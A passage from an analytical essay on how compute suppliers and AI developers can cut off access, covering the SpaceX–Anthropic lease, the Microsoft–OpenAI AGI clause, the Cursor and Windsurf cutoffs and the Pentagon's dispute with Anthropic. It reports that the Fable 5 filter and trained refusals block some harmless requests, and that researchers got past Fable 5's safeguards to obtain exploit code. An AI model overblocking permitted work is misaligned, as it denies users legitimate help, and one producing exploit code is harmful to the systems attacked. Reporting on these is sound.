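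The statement may have no legal force. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, notes that it was missing from the press release and that it was unclear whether the contract contained it. It is also missing from the passages that reporters have since quoted from the two companies' prospectuses. If the contract has no such clause, SpaceX would probably breach the contract by taking back the chips during the lock-in, unless another term allowed it. After the lock-in, SpaceX can leave on 90 days' notice without giving a reason, so a harm clause would expand its rights only if it let SpaceX act during the lock-in or faster than in 90 days.

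The clause would first need a definition of harm to work as a condition. Musk's posts contain two different tests. One is whether a company takes the right steps, which a reviewer could check from its conduct before anything goes wrong. The other is whether its AI harms humanity, which depends on what happens afterwards. It is also unclear whether a crime that one customer commits with Claude's help would count as an action by the AI, or how many people the harm would have to affect. Musk has used such words broadly. In a post of 12 February, quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, he accused Claude of hating several groups of people, including whites, Asians and men, and called this "misanthropic and evil". If the clause were read that broadly, a dispute about a chatbot's political bias could end the supply of compute.

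Someone would also have to decide whether the harm had occurred. Musk called Anthropic evil in February and approved of it in May, after a week in which he met its staff. If his opinion were the test, SpaceX could have justified a cutoff in February but not in May. Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed, thought the provision's wording mattered less than who administered it, and put the deal's chance of surviving two years at 80 per cent. Musk also heads a competing AI developer, so even a sincere finding of harm would look like a pretext. A court or an arbitrator would be more credible but would need a definition of harm to apply.

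Evidence of harm would also be hard to get. SpaceX runs the building and can presumably measure how much electricity and network traffic Anthropic uses, but it could learn little from those figures about what a model does for its users. To learn more, it would need records from Anthropic, which has a strong reason to keep them from a competitor. An independent inspector could review the records without passing them on. Even if SpaceX had proof of harm, taking back the chips in Memphis would not stop Claude, because Anthropic also runs it on the cloud companies' hardware. The cutoff would punish Anthropic and reduce its capacity, but the harmful model could stay in use.

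Musk softened his position in the late-May posts about the lease, writing that SpaceX "won't leave them hanging and will provide a reasonable off-ramp". This promised an orderly exit but not continued supply, and he didn't say how long the exit would last. Anthropic would probably struggle to enforce a post on X against a written contract that sets the notice period at 90 days. The promise is also hard to reconcile with the earlier statement, since a supplier that believed a customer's AI was harming humanity would not want to give that customer more time.

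### A landlord that is also a competitor

SpaceX would gain in one way from cutting Anthropic off, because its Grok models compete with Claude. This mattered little in May because, according to Musk, SpaceX had already moved its training from Colossus 1 to the newer Colossus II. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had run into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres, so the site was worth less to SpaceX than its size suggests. But Anthropic's agreements also cover part of Colossus II, where SpaceX was training Grok 5, according to the prospectus passage that Willison (2026) reproduces. Anthropic and SpaceX therefore compete more directly for the same chips at Colossus II.

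However, SpaceX has a strong reason to find that no harm has occurred, because it would otherwise lose about a third of its revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, a single customer, which SpaceX called Customer B, supplied 34.5 per cent of its revenue, or about $5 billion. Bloomberg reported, citing one person familiar with the matter, that the customer was Anthropic. Much of this income is probably profit, because SpaceX has already paid for the buildings and chips. An analyst told Roytburg in May that the first Colossus lease would bring in $3 billion to $4 billion a year, of which more than $2.5 billion would be cash profit. The third-quarter results make SpaceX's claim in June that it did not depend on Anthropic less plausible.

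How much SpaceX would lose by cutting Anthropic off depends on the market. In June SpaceX told the regulator that it could easily rent the capacity to others because compute was scarce. But by late November it had cut its asking price for small groups of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12, according to ITHome's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”*. Musk replied that prices were falling only for small groups and rising for large ones. New Street Research, quoted in CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt*, thought that SpaceX was merely bringing small customers' prices close to what Anthropic and Google already paid. If prices for large groups fell too, SpaceX would lose more by cutting Anthropic off, and Anthropic could use the same 90-day clause to ask for a discount.

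Concern for its reputation should restrain SpaceX too, though its record with other customers is mixed. According to Willison, the night before Anthropic's announcement, xAI told users it would shut down several Grok models in about two weeks. One user who had just spent time and money moving to one of those models said he would never depend on the company's products again.

### Whether anyone has given notice

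No outlet had reported a notice of termination from either side by early December 2026, but there were rumours that Anthropic might leave. On 11 November an account on X circulated notes from a meeting between Anthropic and financial analysts. According to the notes, the SpaceX contract would not run past mid-2027, which would fit a notice given as soon as the lock-ins ended. Neither company confirmed the notes, Infobae reports, and Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. A week later he told a conference that Anthropic was "extremely likely" to keep renting and would probably want another 10 gigawatts. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* notes that Anthropic had announced no such order. SpaceX's total capacity at the end of September was 1.7 gigawatts.

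Later in November the research firm SemiAnalysis told clients that Anthropic might not renew its lease of about 50,000 older Nvidia chips, and that SpaceX was already offering them to others at about $5 an hour each. CafeF puts the income from these chips at about $2.2 billion a year, which is about 6 per cent of what Anthropic would pay SpaceX at the full rate. On 4 December, Shaw (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk Spacex Google Computing Deal* that Anthropic had "handed back" a batch of older chips that week. No other report confirms this. If it is true, then given the lock-in, SpaceX probably agreed to take the chips back early, unless they had separate terms.

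### Suppliers that own part of their customer

Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic as well as renting compute to it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* puts Amazon's economic stake at about 9 per cent and Google's at 6.6 per cent or more. Both also earn fees when their cloud customers buy access to Claude. If either company cut off Anthropic, it would lose rent and some of its own sales, and its shares in Anthropic would fall in value, so the stakes work somewhat like Williamson's hostages. Microsoft also earns fees when its cloud customers buy access to Claude.

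The same stakes make the cloud companies poor enforcers of a safety condition, since they would share the cost of any penalty they imposed. They also have competing AI models, and Anthropic warned investors that they can see its prices and commercial terms and could favour their own models. A cloud company might be able to harm Anthropic without cutting it off, by delivering new capacity slowly or promoting its own model to the customers they share.

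Some of the investment also depends on Anthropic's growth. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*, Amazon agreed to provide up to $15 billion in three equal parts as Anthropic reaches set levels of computing capacity. Google has tied some of its funding to performance targets. These funding promises are revocable in a sense, because the money stops if Anthropic misses a target. The conditions encourage Anthropic to expand, whereas a safety condition would sometimes require it to slow down.

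### Customers who can leave first

Anthropic has committed to buy far more from its suppliers than its customers have committed to buy from it. In the first half of 2026 it had revenue of $16.28 billion, about 80 per cent of it from businesses that pay according to use. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of these customers can reduce their use or terminate with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases. In the twelve months after 30 September, $69.8 billion of Anthropic's own commitments fell due.

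Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, a yearly rate of about $68 billion. If revenue fell by 25%, Anthropic would take in about $51 billion a year, roughly $19 billion less than it owed in those twelve months, before paying staff. Anthropic could cover that shortfall for some time. Sean counts $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit at the end of September, and the share offering in November raised about $81 billion more. But the commitments continue into the 2030s, and by 10 November they totalled about $900 billion. To reduce the risk, Anthropic now offers large customers lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimums, which passes part of its obligation on to them.

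The mismatch raises L in the deterrence inequality, the loss that the compute customer, here Anthropic, would suffer from a cutoff. Anthropic used the Colossus capacity to raise Claude's usage limits. If SpaceX took that capacity back, Anthropic might have to lower the limits again, and its own customers without long contracts could move to a competitor the same day. Anthropic could therefore lose business during a short suspension and not regain it once the capacity was restored.

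The mismatch affects Anthropic's decisions even without any threat. If Anthropic withdrew a model for three months to investigate a danger, its customers could stop paying at once, but it would still owe Google, Amazon and Microsoft their minimum payments, which come to more than $8 billion for that period when averaged over the contracts. Cancelling the SpaceX agreements would save little in so short a time, because even after the lock-ins end, Anthropic would owe about $9 billion in fees for the 90-day notice period.

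## When a developer can end another company's access: Microsoft, Windsurf and Cursor

Anthropic depends on a few suppliers for compute and is itself a supplier to companies that depend on Claude. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, also supplies its models to other businesses. Most of these customers use accounts that Anthropic or OpenAI can close. Microsoft has had a stronger position because its licence from OpenAI covers the model weights. But for years that licence contained a condition that could have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most valuable future technology.

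### Microsoft's rights and the arrival of AGI

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs, and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly a machine that can do most of the work people do. Microsoft's rights would not extend to a system at that level.

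The 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, it defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work." The wording nearly matches OpenAI's 2018 charter. It is vague for a contract term, because "most" work could mean most occupations, most hours or most wages, and the definition does not specify whether a system must have done the work or only be able to do it.

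OpenAI's own nonprofit board, which then had six members, would decide when the company had attained AGI. That system would then be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft", as VentureBeat quotes OpenAI. The IP (intellectual property) licenses covered the right to use OpenAI's models and methods. The clause seems to have been meant to serve OpenAI's stated mission, that AGI benefit all of humanity, by keeping AGI out of one investor's hands.

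The two companies later agreed on a test based on profit. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, cites a report by The Information that under their 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. Because the test was about the ability to earn that sum, somebody would still have to predict whether a system making $5 billion a year could eventually make $100 billion. Even so, a sum of money looks easier to check than "most economically valuable work". Profit also has little to do with danger. A system that could design weapons but sold badly would fail the test, and a harmless but very popular one might pass.

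### Why the condition was unstable

OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so too early (Fortune, 2025). By then Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into the company. The buyer in the investment example above could work out whether to invest because the chance of revocation was fixed. In Microsoft's case, OpenAI controlled that chance, and it stood to gain from declaring AGI because it would no longer have to share its best technology. OpenAI could also engage in hold-up by raising the possibility of a declaration whenever it wanted better terms.

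Microsoft could have challenged a premature declaration of AGI in court. A judge would then have had to decide whether a machine outperforms people at most valuable work, using evidence that OpenAI largely controlled. OpenAI relied on Microsoft for money and compute, and a declaration would have damaged the relationship, so it might have kept quiet even about a real AGI. Either a declaration or silence could have been a bargaining move, so outsiders could not have learned much about the technology from either.

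In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI changed the arrangement as part of a wider deal in which Microsoft received about 27 per cent of OpenAI's new for-profit company. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. The companies also set fixed end dates for several of Microsoft's rights. They amended the terms again in April 2026.

| Term | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
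|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on AGI | OpenAI | OpenAI declares it, a panel verifies it | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Pre-AGI technology only | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights | Until AGI | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Pre-AGI technology only | Until the panel verifies AGI, or through 2030 if that is sooner | Not mentioned |
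| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Pre-AGI technology only | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap, whatever OpenAI's technology can do |

The panel protected Microsoft against a false declaration of AGI but not against OpenAI's failure to make one, because under the published terms the process began only when OpenAI declared AGI. If both companies preferred to carry on as before, neither would have consulted the panel. The panel's answer also mattered less than the board's earlier decision. The companies' definition of research methods excluded model weights and the code that runs the models, so Microsoft would have kept what it needed to operate OpenAI's systems.

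Under the October agreement, if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before OpenAI had declared it, compute limits would apply to those models. This condition was easier to measure because an auditor could count chips and hours without having to define intelligence. But the limits were well above the compute used to train the leading models of the time, so they would not have affected Microsoft immediately.

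In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said jointly that the October terms still applied. Two months later OpenAI (2026) announced the amendment, under which it would keep paying Microsoft through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison infers from this wording that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Decoder reports that it has been removed. OpenAI did not mention the rights to research methods in the announcement, so the panel might still have a role there.

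The change gave Microsoft payments that no declaration could stop, and it gave OpenAI the freedom to sell its products through any cloud company. The public got nothing obvious in return for losing the clause that was supposed to protect it. Microsoft and OpenAI could agree to drop the clause because they were the only parties to it.

### Windsurf and a purchase that never happened

Windsurf makes a code editor that lets programmers choose among AI models from several developers. In June 2025, while the press was reporting that OpenAI would buy the company for about $3 billion, Anthropic cut nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude 3 series models. Varun Mohan, Windsurf's chief executive, wrote on X that he had received less than five days' notice and had wanted to pay for the full capacity.

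Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at a conference that week that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He added that Anthropic was short of compute and wanted to keep it for lasting partnerships. Both reasons were commercial, and he did not accuse Windsurf of misusing the models. The companies did not publish their contract, so it is unclear which clause Anthropic relied on. If the contract let Anthropic reduce the capacity it supplied, Anthropic may not have needed to terminate the contract.

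Windsurf bought some Claude capacity from other companies that hosted the model, let users connect their own Anthropic accounts, and cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in its editor. It had lost most of its Claude supply because OpenAI planned to buy it, but that purchase fell through. In July another startup, Cognition, bought Windsurf, and Anthropic restored its access.

### Cursor and the change-of-control clause

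Cursor, another code editor, had used OpenAI's models for nearly four years when SpaceX agreed to buy it for $60 billion in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX wanted a coding tool to compete with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and was already training a model jointly with Cursor. SpaceX completed the purchase on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would end its contract with Cursor and proposed to shut off access on 12 November.

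According to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), Cursor had a custom agreement that let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of control, meaning a change in who owns or controls the customer. OpenAI wrote that it was giving the maximum notice the contract provided, with access ending on 12 November, 76 days after the announcement. That date was exactly 90 days after SpaceX closed the purchase, so the window may have been 90 days long. Cursor could choose an earlier date, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*. In the meantime, OpenAI would not supply Cursor with new models, including Astra, its most capable.

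OpenAI's stated reason was that it could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms of service. It wrote that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI are now both part of SpaceX. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of any breach.

The clause therefore used a trigger that anyone could check, a change of owner, but left OpenAI free to decide how to respond. A short time limit gives a supplier a reason to give notice first and negotiate afterwards. If OpenAI had waited to see how SpaceX behaved, it would have lost this right to cancel and might later have had to prove a breach.

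Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor who had become a SpaceX executive, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure for our business". According to tbreak, which quotes him, Cursor could still offer SpaceX's Grok models and those of Anthropic and Google. Developers could also keep using OpenAI's models in the editor by entering their own API keys (the codes that identify a paying account) and paying OpenAI's standard prices.

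When 12 November came, OpenAI extended Cursor's access instead of ending it. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that it set no new end date. On 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the Cursor editor Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement lets SpaceX offer the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, in the editor. OpenAI said that the deal strengthened protections around the use of its models and their outputs, and that technical work by both teams had made it possible. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

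If OpenAI's description is accurate, a threat to revoke access led to new conditions on how a customer uses a frontier model in about three months. But the companies haven't published the protections, so outsiders can't tell how strict they are or who checks them. According to Clubic, TechCrunch suggested commercial motives for the reversal, though nobody has confirmed them. OpenAI may have wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public, while SpaceX may have wanted to protect its $60 billion purchase and might also hope to rent OpenAI compute.

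### Who owns the customer

In September 2025, Anthropic made ownership a general reason to refuse access. It already refused to serve customers in China and some other countries, and it extended the ban to any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in those countries, wherever the customer operates. For instance, a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group could no longer use Claude.

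Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It also feared they would use Claude to help build competing models or pass Claude's abilities on to the military. Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, quickly offered to move affected customers to its own models, so the rule probably sent some of them to a competitor.

An ownership threshold is easier to apply than a judgement about trust. A customer can work out in advance whether it qualifies, and Anthropic has less room to make exceptions for large accounts. But a Chinese investor with 40 per cent of the shares and a right to appoint the directors may control a company without crossing the threshold. Anthropic also needs accurate information about owners, which may be hard to get when one holding company owns another in a country with private share registers.

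### What standard terms allow

Large customers such as Cursor negotiate their own agreements, but most customers accept the developer's standard terms. Under Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms, either side can terminate for convenience, but Anthropic must give 30 days' notice. If those terms had governed Windsurf's contract, less than five days' notice would have been too short for a termination for convenience. Anthropic can suspend service faster, for example if it reasonably believes that the customer has broken its usage rules or that supplying the customer would be illegal. It can also suspend service if continuing would cause a "material increase in the cost of providing the Services". The terms exclude liability for the customer's losses during a suspension.

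OpenAI's 2025 terms of use for individuals let it suspend or terminate an account if the user has broken the rules or the law requires it. It may also do so if use of the service "could cause risk or harm to OpenAI, our users, or anyone else." Because this covers possible harm to anyone, OpenAI could justify cutting off many users who had done nothing wrong. Business customers have separate terms.

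Developers have good reasons to want some of this freedom. If an attacker is using a stolen account to break into a hospital's systems, the developer should not have to give the customer 30 days to fix the problem before cutting off access. But a right to end access because of cost lets a supplier put its own finances ahead of the customer's work, as SpaceX would if it took back its chips during a shortage. A contract like this gives little protection to a customer that spends heavily to adapt its product to one model.

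### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later because the US government had imposed export controls on it and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic gave only to selected partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred access by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans.

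The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later tested less capable models and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could also produce the exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but other researchers could repeat the test.

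To resolve the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The Department of Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day. A group of American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 a few days earlier. Customers got back a slightly different product, because the new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

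Because the standard commercial terms allow suspension on legal grounds and exclude liability for it, customers could do little about the interruption. A company with only American staff might have argued that supplying it was still legal, but it would have been unlikely to get a hearing within 18 days, and it would have had to overcome the exclusion of liability to recover any losses. In its announcement, Anthropic thanked users for their patience but did not mention refunds. Customers could still use its older models, which the order did not cover.

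Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. Such checks would be intrusive but would let a developer obey a similar order without cutting off everyone.

Anthropic soon planned to restrict access itself. Ordinary subscriptions included Fable 5 only until 7 July, after which users would have to buy credits. After complaints, Anthropic extended the period to 12 July, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026). A subscriber who had paid for a month in June could therefore lose access to the best model twice, first because of a government order and then because of a price change, while the subscription continued.

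### Promises to the next customer

When a company builds a product on someone else's model, its customers often ask it to promise that the product will keep working. According to Mondaq, sellers of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as issuing refunds, respond that they buy model access on standard terms they cannot negotiate, and that they cannot predict when the developer will change, restrict or retire a model. If they promised continuity and could not provide it, they would owe their customers damages and could recover nothing from the developer.

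Suppose a company promises its customers 180 days' notice before it withdraws a feature, but the developer gives the company 76 days' notice, as OpenAI gave Cursor. The company must cover the other 104 days with another model or pay for breaking its promise. If the developer gives only 30 days' notice, the company must cover 150 days. All its customers would lose the feature on the same day, so it could not use the income from some to compensate the others.

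Software sellers faced a similar problem when they moved to the cloud. According to Mondaq, they at first tried to exclude cloud failures from their promises, but eventually accepted some of the risk and managed it with spare capacity, recovery plans and insurance. Spare capacity helps less with models, because two models rarely behave alike. An agent that decides which complaints deserve a refund may decide differently after a switch to another model, or after the developer retunes the existing one. The seller therefore can't easily promise that the same customers will get refunds, even if the service never stops.

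Mondaq nevertheless rejects a blanket disclaimer, because the seller chose the model and charges for the finished service. The seller can agree to warn customers promptly of a change, test a substitute in advance, and let customers suspend the affected function. If no substitute works, it can offer a refund and help with switching to another service. These promises cost money, but the seller can keep them without the developer's cooperation. An editor such as Cursor that already offers models from several developers can also guarantee programmers a capable model, as long as it does not specify which developer will supply it.

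### Protection or competition

Developers say they need to cut off some customers to protect their models. A customer can train a competing model on a model's answers (distillation), resell access to people the developer would refuse, or remove safeguards the developer expected it to keep. The developer may find out only after the damage is done, and it cannot remove what a competitor's model has already learned. OpenAI had more reason than most to worry about Cursor, because Cursor's new owner was training its own coding model and had admitted that another of its businesses had broken OpenAI's terms.

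Critics complain that developers use model access against competitors. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) describes OpenAI's decision as turning model access into a "competitive instrument" and argues that it strengthened Codex. The timing supports this view, because OpenAI had supplied Cursor for years and acted only when a competitor bought it. Programmers could also keep using OpenAI's models in the same editor with their own API keys. If SpaceX could still see the answers that passed through its software, this exception left much of the risk that OpenAI said it wanted to avoid. However, each of those programmers would have had a direct contract with OpenAI, so OpenAI could have closed a suspicious account without affecting the others.

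The December settlement does not decide the matter. SpaceX still owned the editor and Musk still ran SpaceX, so the history OpenAI had cited in August had not changed. A further promise from a company OpenAI accused of breaking its promises would give it little assurance. Technical controls could have made a difference, such as a new ability to detect large-scale harvesting of answers, and OpenAI did mention technical progress. Without a description of these controls, commercial interest explains the reversal about as well as they do.

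Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf is easier to judge, since Kaplan openly gave commercial reasons. A company may choose its customers, within the limits of competition law, and refusing to help a competitor is not dishonest. But a developer that cuts off customers for commercial reasons will find it harder to persuade people that its next cutoff is about safety. The withdrawal of Fable 5 is more convincing because Anthropic obeyed the order and lost sales, even though it disagreed about the danger.

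A developer could make its safety reasons more believable by publishing the condition for access before it has a particular customer in mind and applying it to friendly companies as well as competitors. Anthropic's ownership rule meets part of this standard, although it also prevents some of Anthropic's competitors from using Claude. OpenAI could have asked an independent reviewer to examine how SpaceX handled answers from OpenAI's models and made continued access depend on the findings.

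## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, knew Anthropic's conditions when it started using Claude and worked under them for about two years. In 2026 it decided that Anthropic was a risk to national security. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts and got opposite results.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

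Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the mostly undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through Anthropic's partner companies. That July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

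The usage policy for this work was looser than the one for ordinary businesses. It let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system chooses a target and attacks it without a human decision.

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these two limits. Once it had delivered a model to the Pentagon's systems, it could not see what users asked, change the model or shut it down. It could only offer a newly trained replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before using. The chance of detecting a breach, d in the deterrence inequality, was therefore close to zero unless someone inside the government reported one.

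Anthropic also trains Claude to refuse certain requests, such as help with making biological weapons. These refusals apply regardless of what the contract allows, and they may block legitimate requests. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over the contract, but trained refusals became central to the government's case.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every limit and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough to control lethal weapons. A promise to obey the law would have addressed neither concern, because a use can be lawful even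 if the model cannot do it safely.

In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Two incidents also made the negotiations harder. In one, according to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that officials could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the company's bans on use. Anthropic was offering to relax an absolute ban, but Michael took the offer as a demand for the power to approve military operations.

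The other incident concerned an overseas operation. Press articles that Anthropic gave the court identified it as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation while speaking to a software vendor. The government's records do not make clear whether the executive was worried about the law, ethics or Claude's reliability. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it.

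### The ultimatum

On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. He told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over the Pentagon.

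Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", but required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

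Hegseth carried out his threat to designate Anthropic but not his threat to invoke the Defense Production Act. Judge Lin found the two hard to reconcile, since using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation meant treating it as a danger. But they had a common purpose, since compulsion under the Act would have taken away Anthropic's power to refuse and the designation removed Anthropic from the supply chain.

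Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced a deal to provide AI to the Pentagon. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". His company had just lost the business, so his judgement is weak evidence of how strong OpenAI's protections were. But the deal shows that Anthropic had little leverage in refusing, because another developer was ready to supply the Pentagon.

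Anthropic stood to lose far more revenue from the punishment than the contract was worth. The $200 million agreement averaged at most $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", because defence contractors would leave as well. It had an incentive to estimate high, but more than 100 business customers had already contacted it with worries about the designation.

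### Two laws on supply chain risk

On 3 March Hegseth made formal determinations under two federal laws, known as Section 3252 and Section 4713. Congress enacted Section 3252 after becoming concerned in 2010 that attackers might reach military systems through the global trade in information technology. Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Both require a written finding that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

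| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Warning to the supplier | No advance notice in the statute itself | Notice and a chance to respond, which the agency may delay in an urgent case |
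| Court | Federal district court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026 |

The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March because, under the 2018 law, challenges under Section 4713 go directly to the D.C. Circuit.

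### Why Judge Lin found retaliation

Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her on 26 March and ruled against the government in August. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have responded the same way even without the speech.

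Much of the evidence of motive came from the government's own documents. In his announcement, Hegseth condemned Anthropic's "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in the memo supporting the designation that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on 4 March, the day after the designation, he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Lin inferred that the Pentagon could accept Anthropic's bargaining position but wanted to punish it for arguing in public.

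Government lawyers replied that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. But they also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model no matter what rights the contract gave the Pentagon. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation even by accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February. If so, the refusal to sign cannot fully explain what the government did.

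She also held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in Section 3252. She read the law as covering covert acts and hacks, and said a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The Pentagon could have used ordinary procurement powers to replace Claude, and Amodei had offered to help with the transition. Nothing in the record showed that officials had considered such alternatives.

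The government's explanation had changed too. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude during a military operation. By 24 March he had replaced this claim with one about the danger of model updates. Michael had also prepared the risk assessment while negotiating with Anthropic, although Pentagon rules gave that task to the under secretary for intelligence. He declared that his office had taken over such assessments for AI, but nobody had changed the rules.

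The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory power to bar contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. Lin also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to a fair process by acting before notifying the company. She rejected Anthropic's claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional authority, and left the Pentagon free to buy from another supplier.

### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation

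The appeals court had favoured the government from the start, refusing in April to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the danger of a court managing military procurement during an active conflict.

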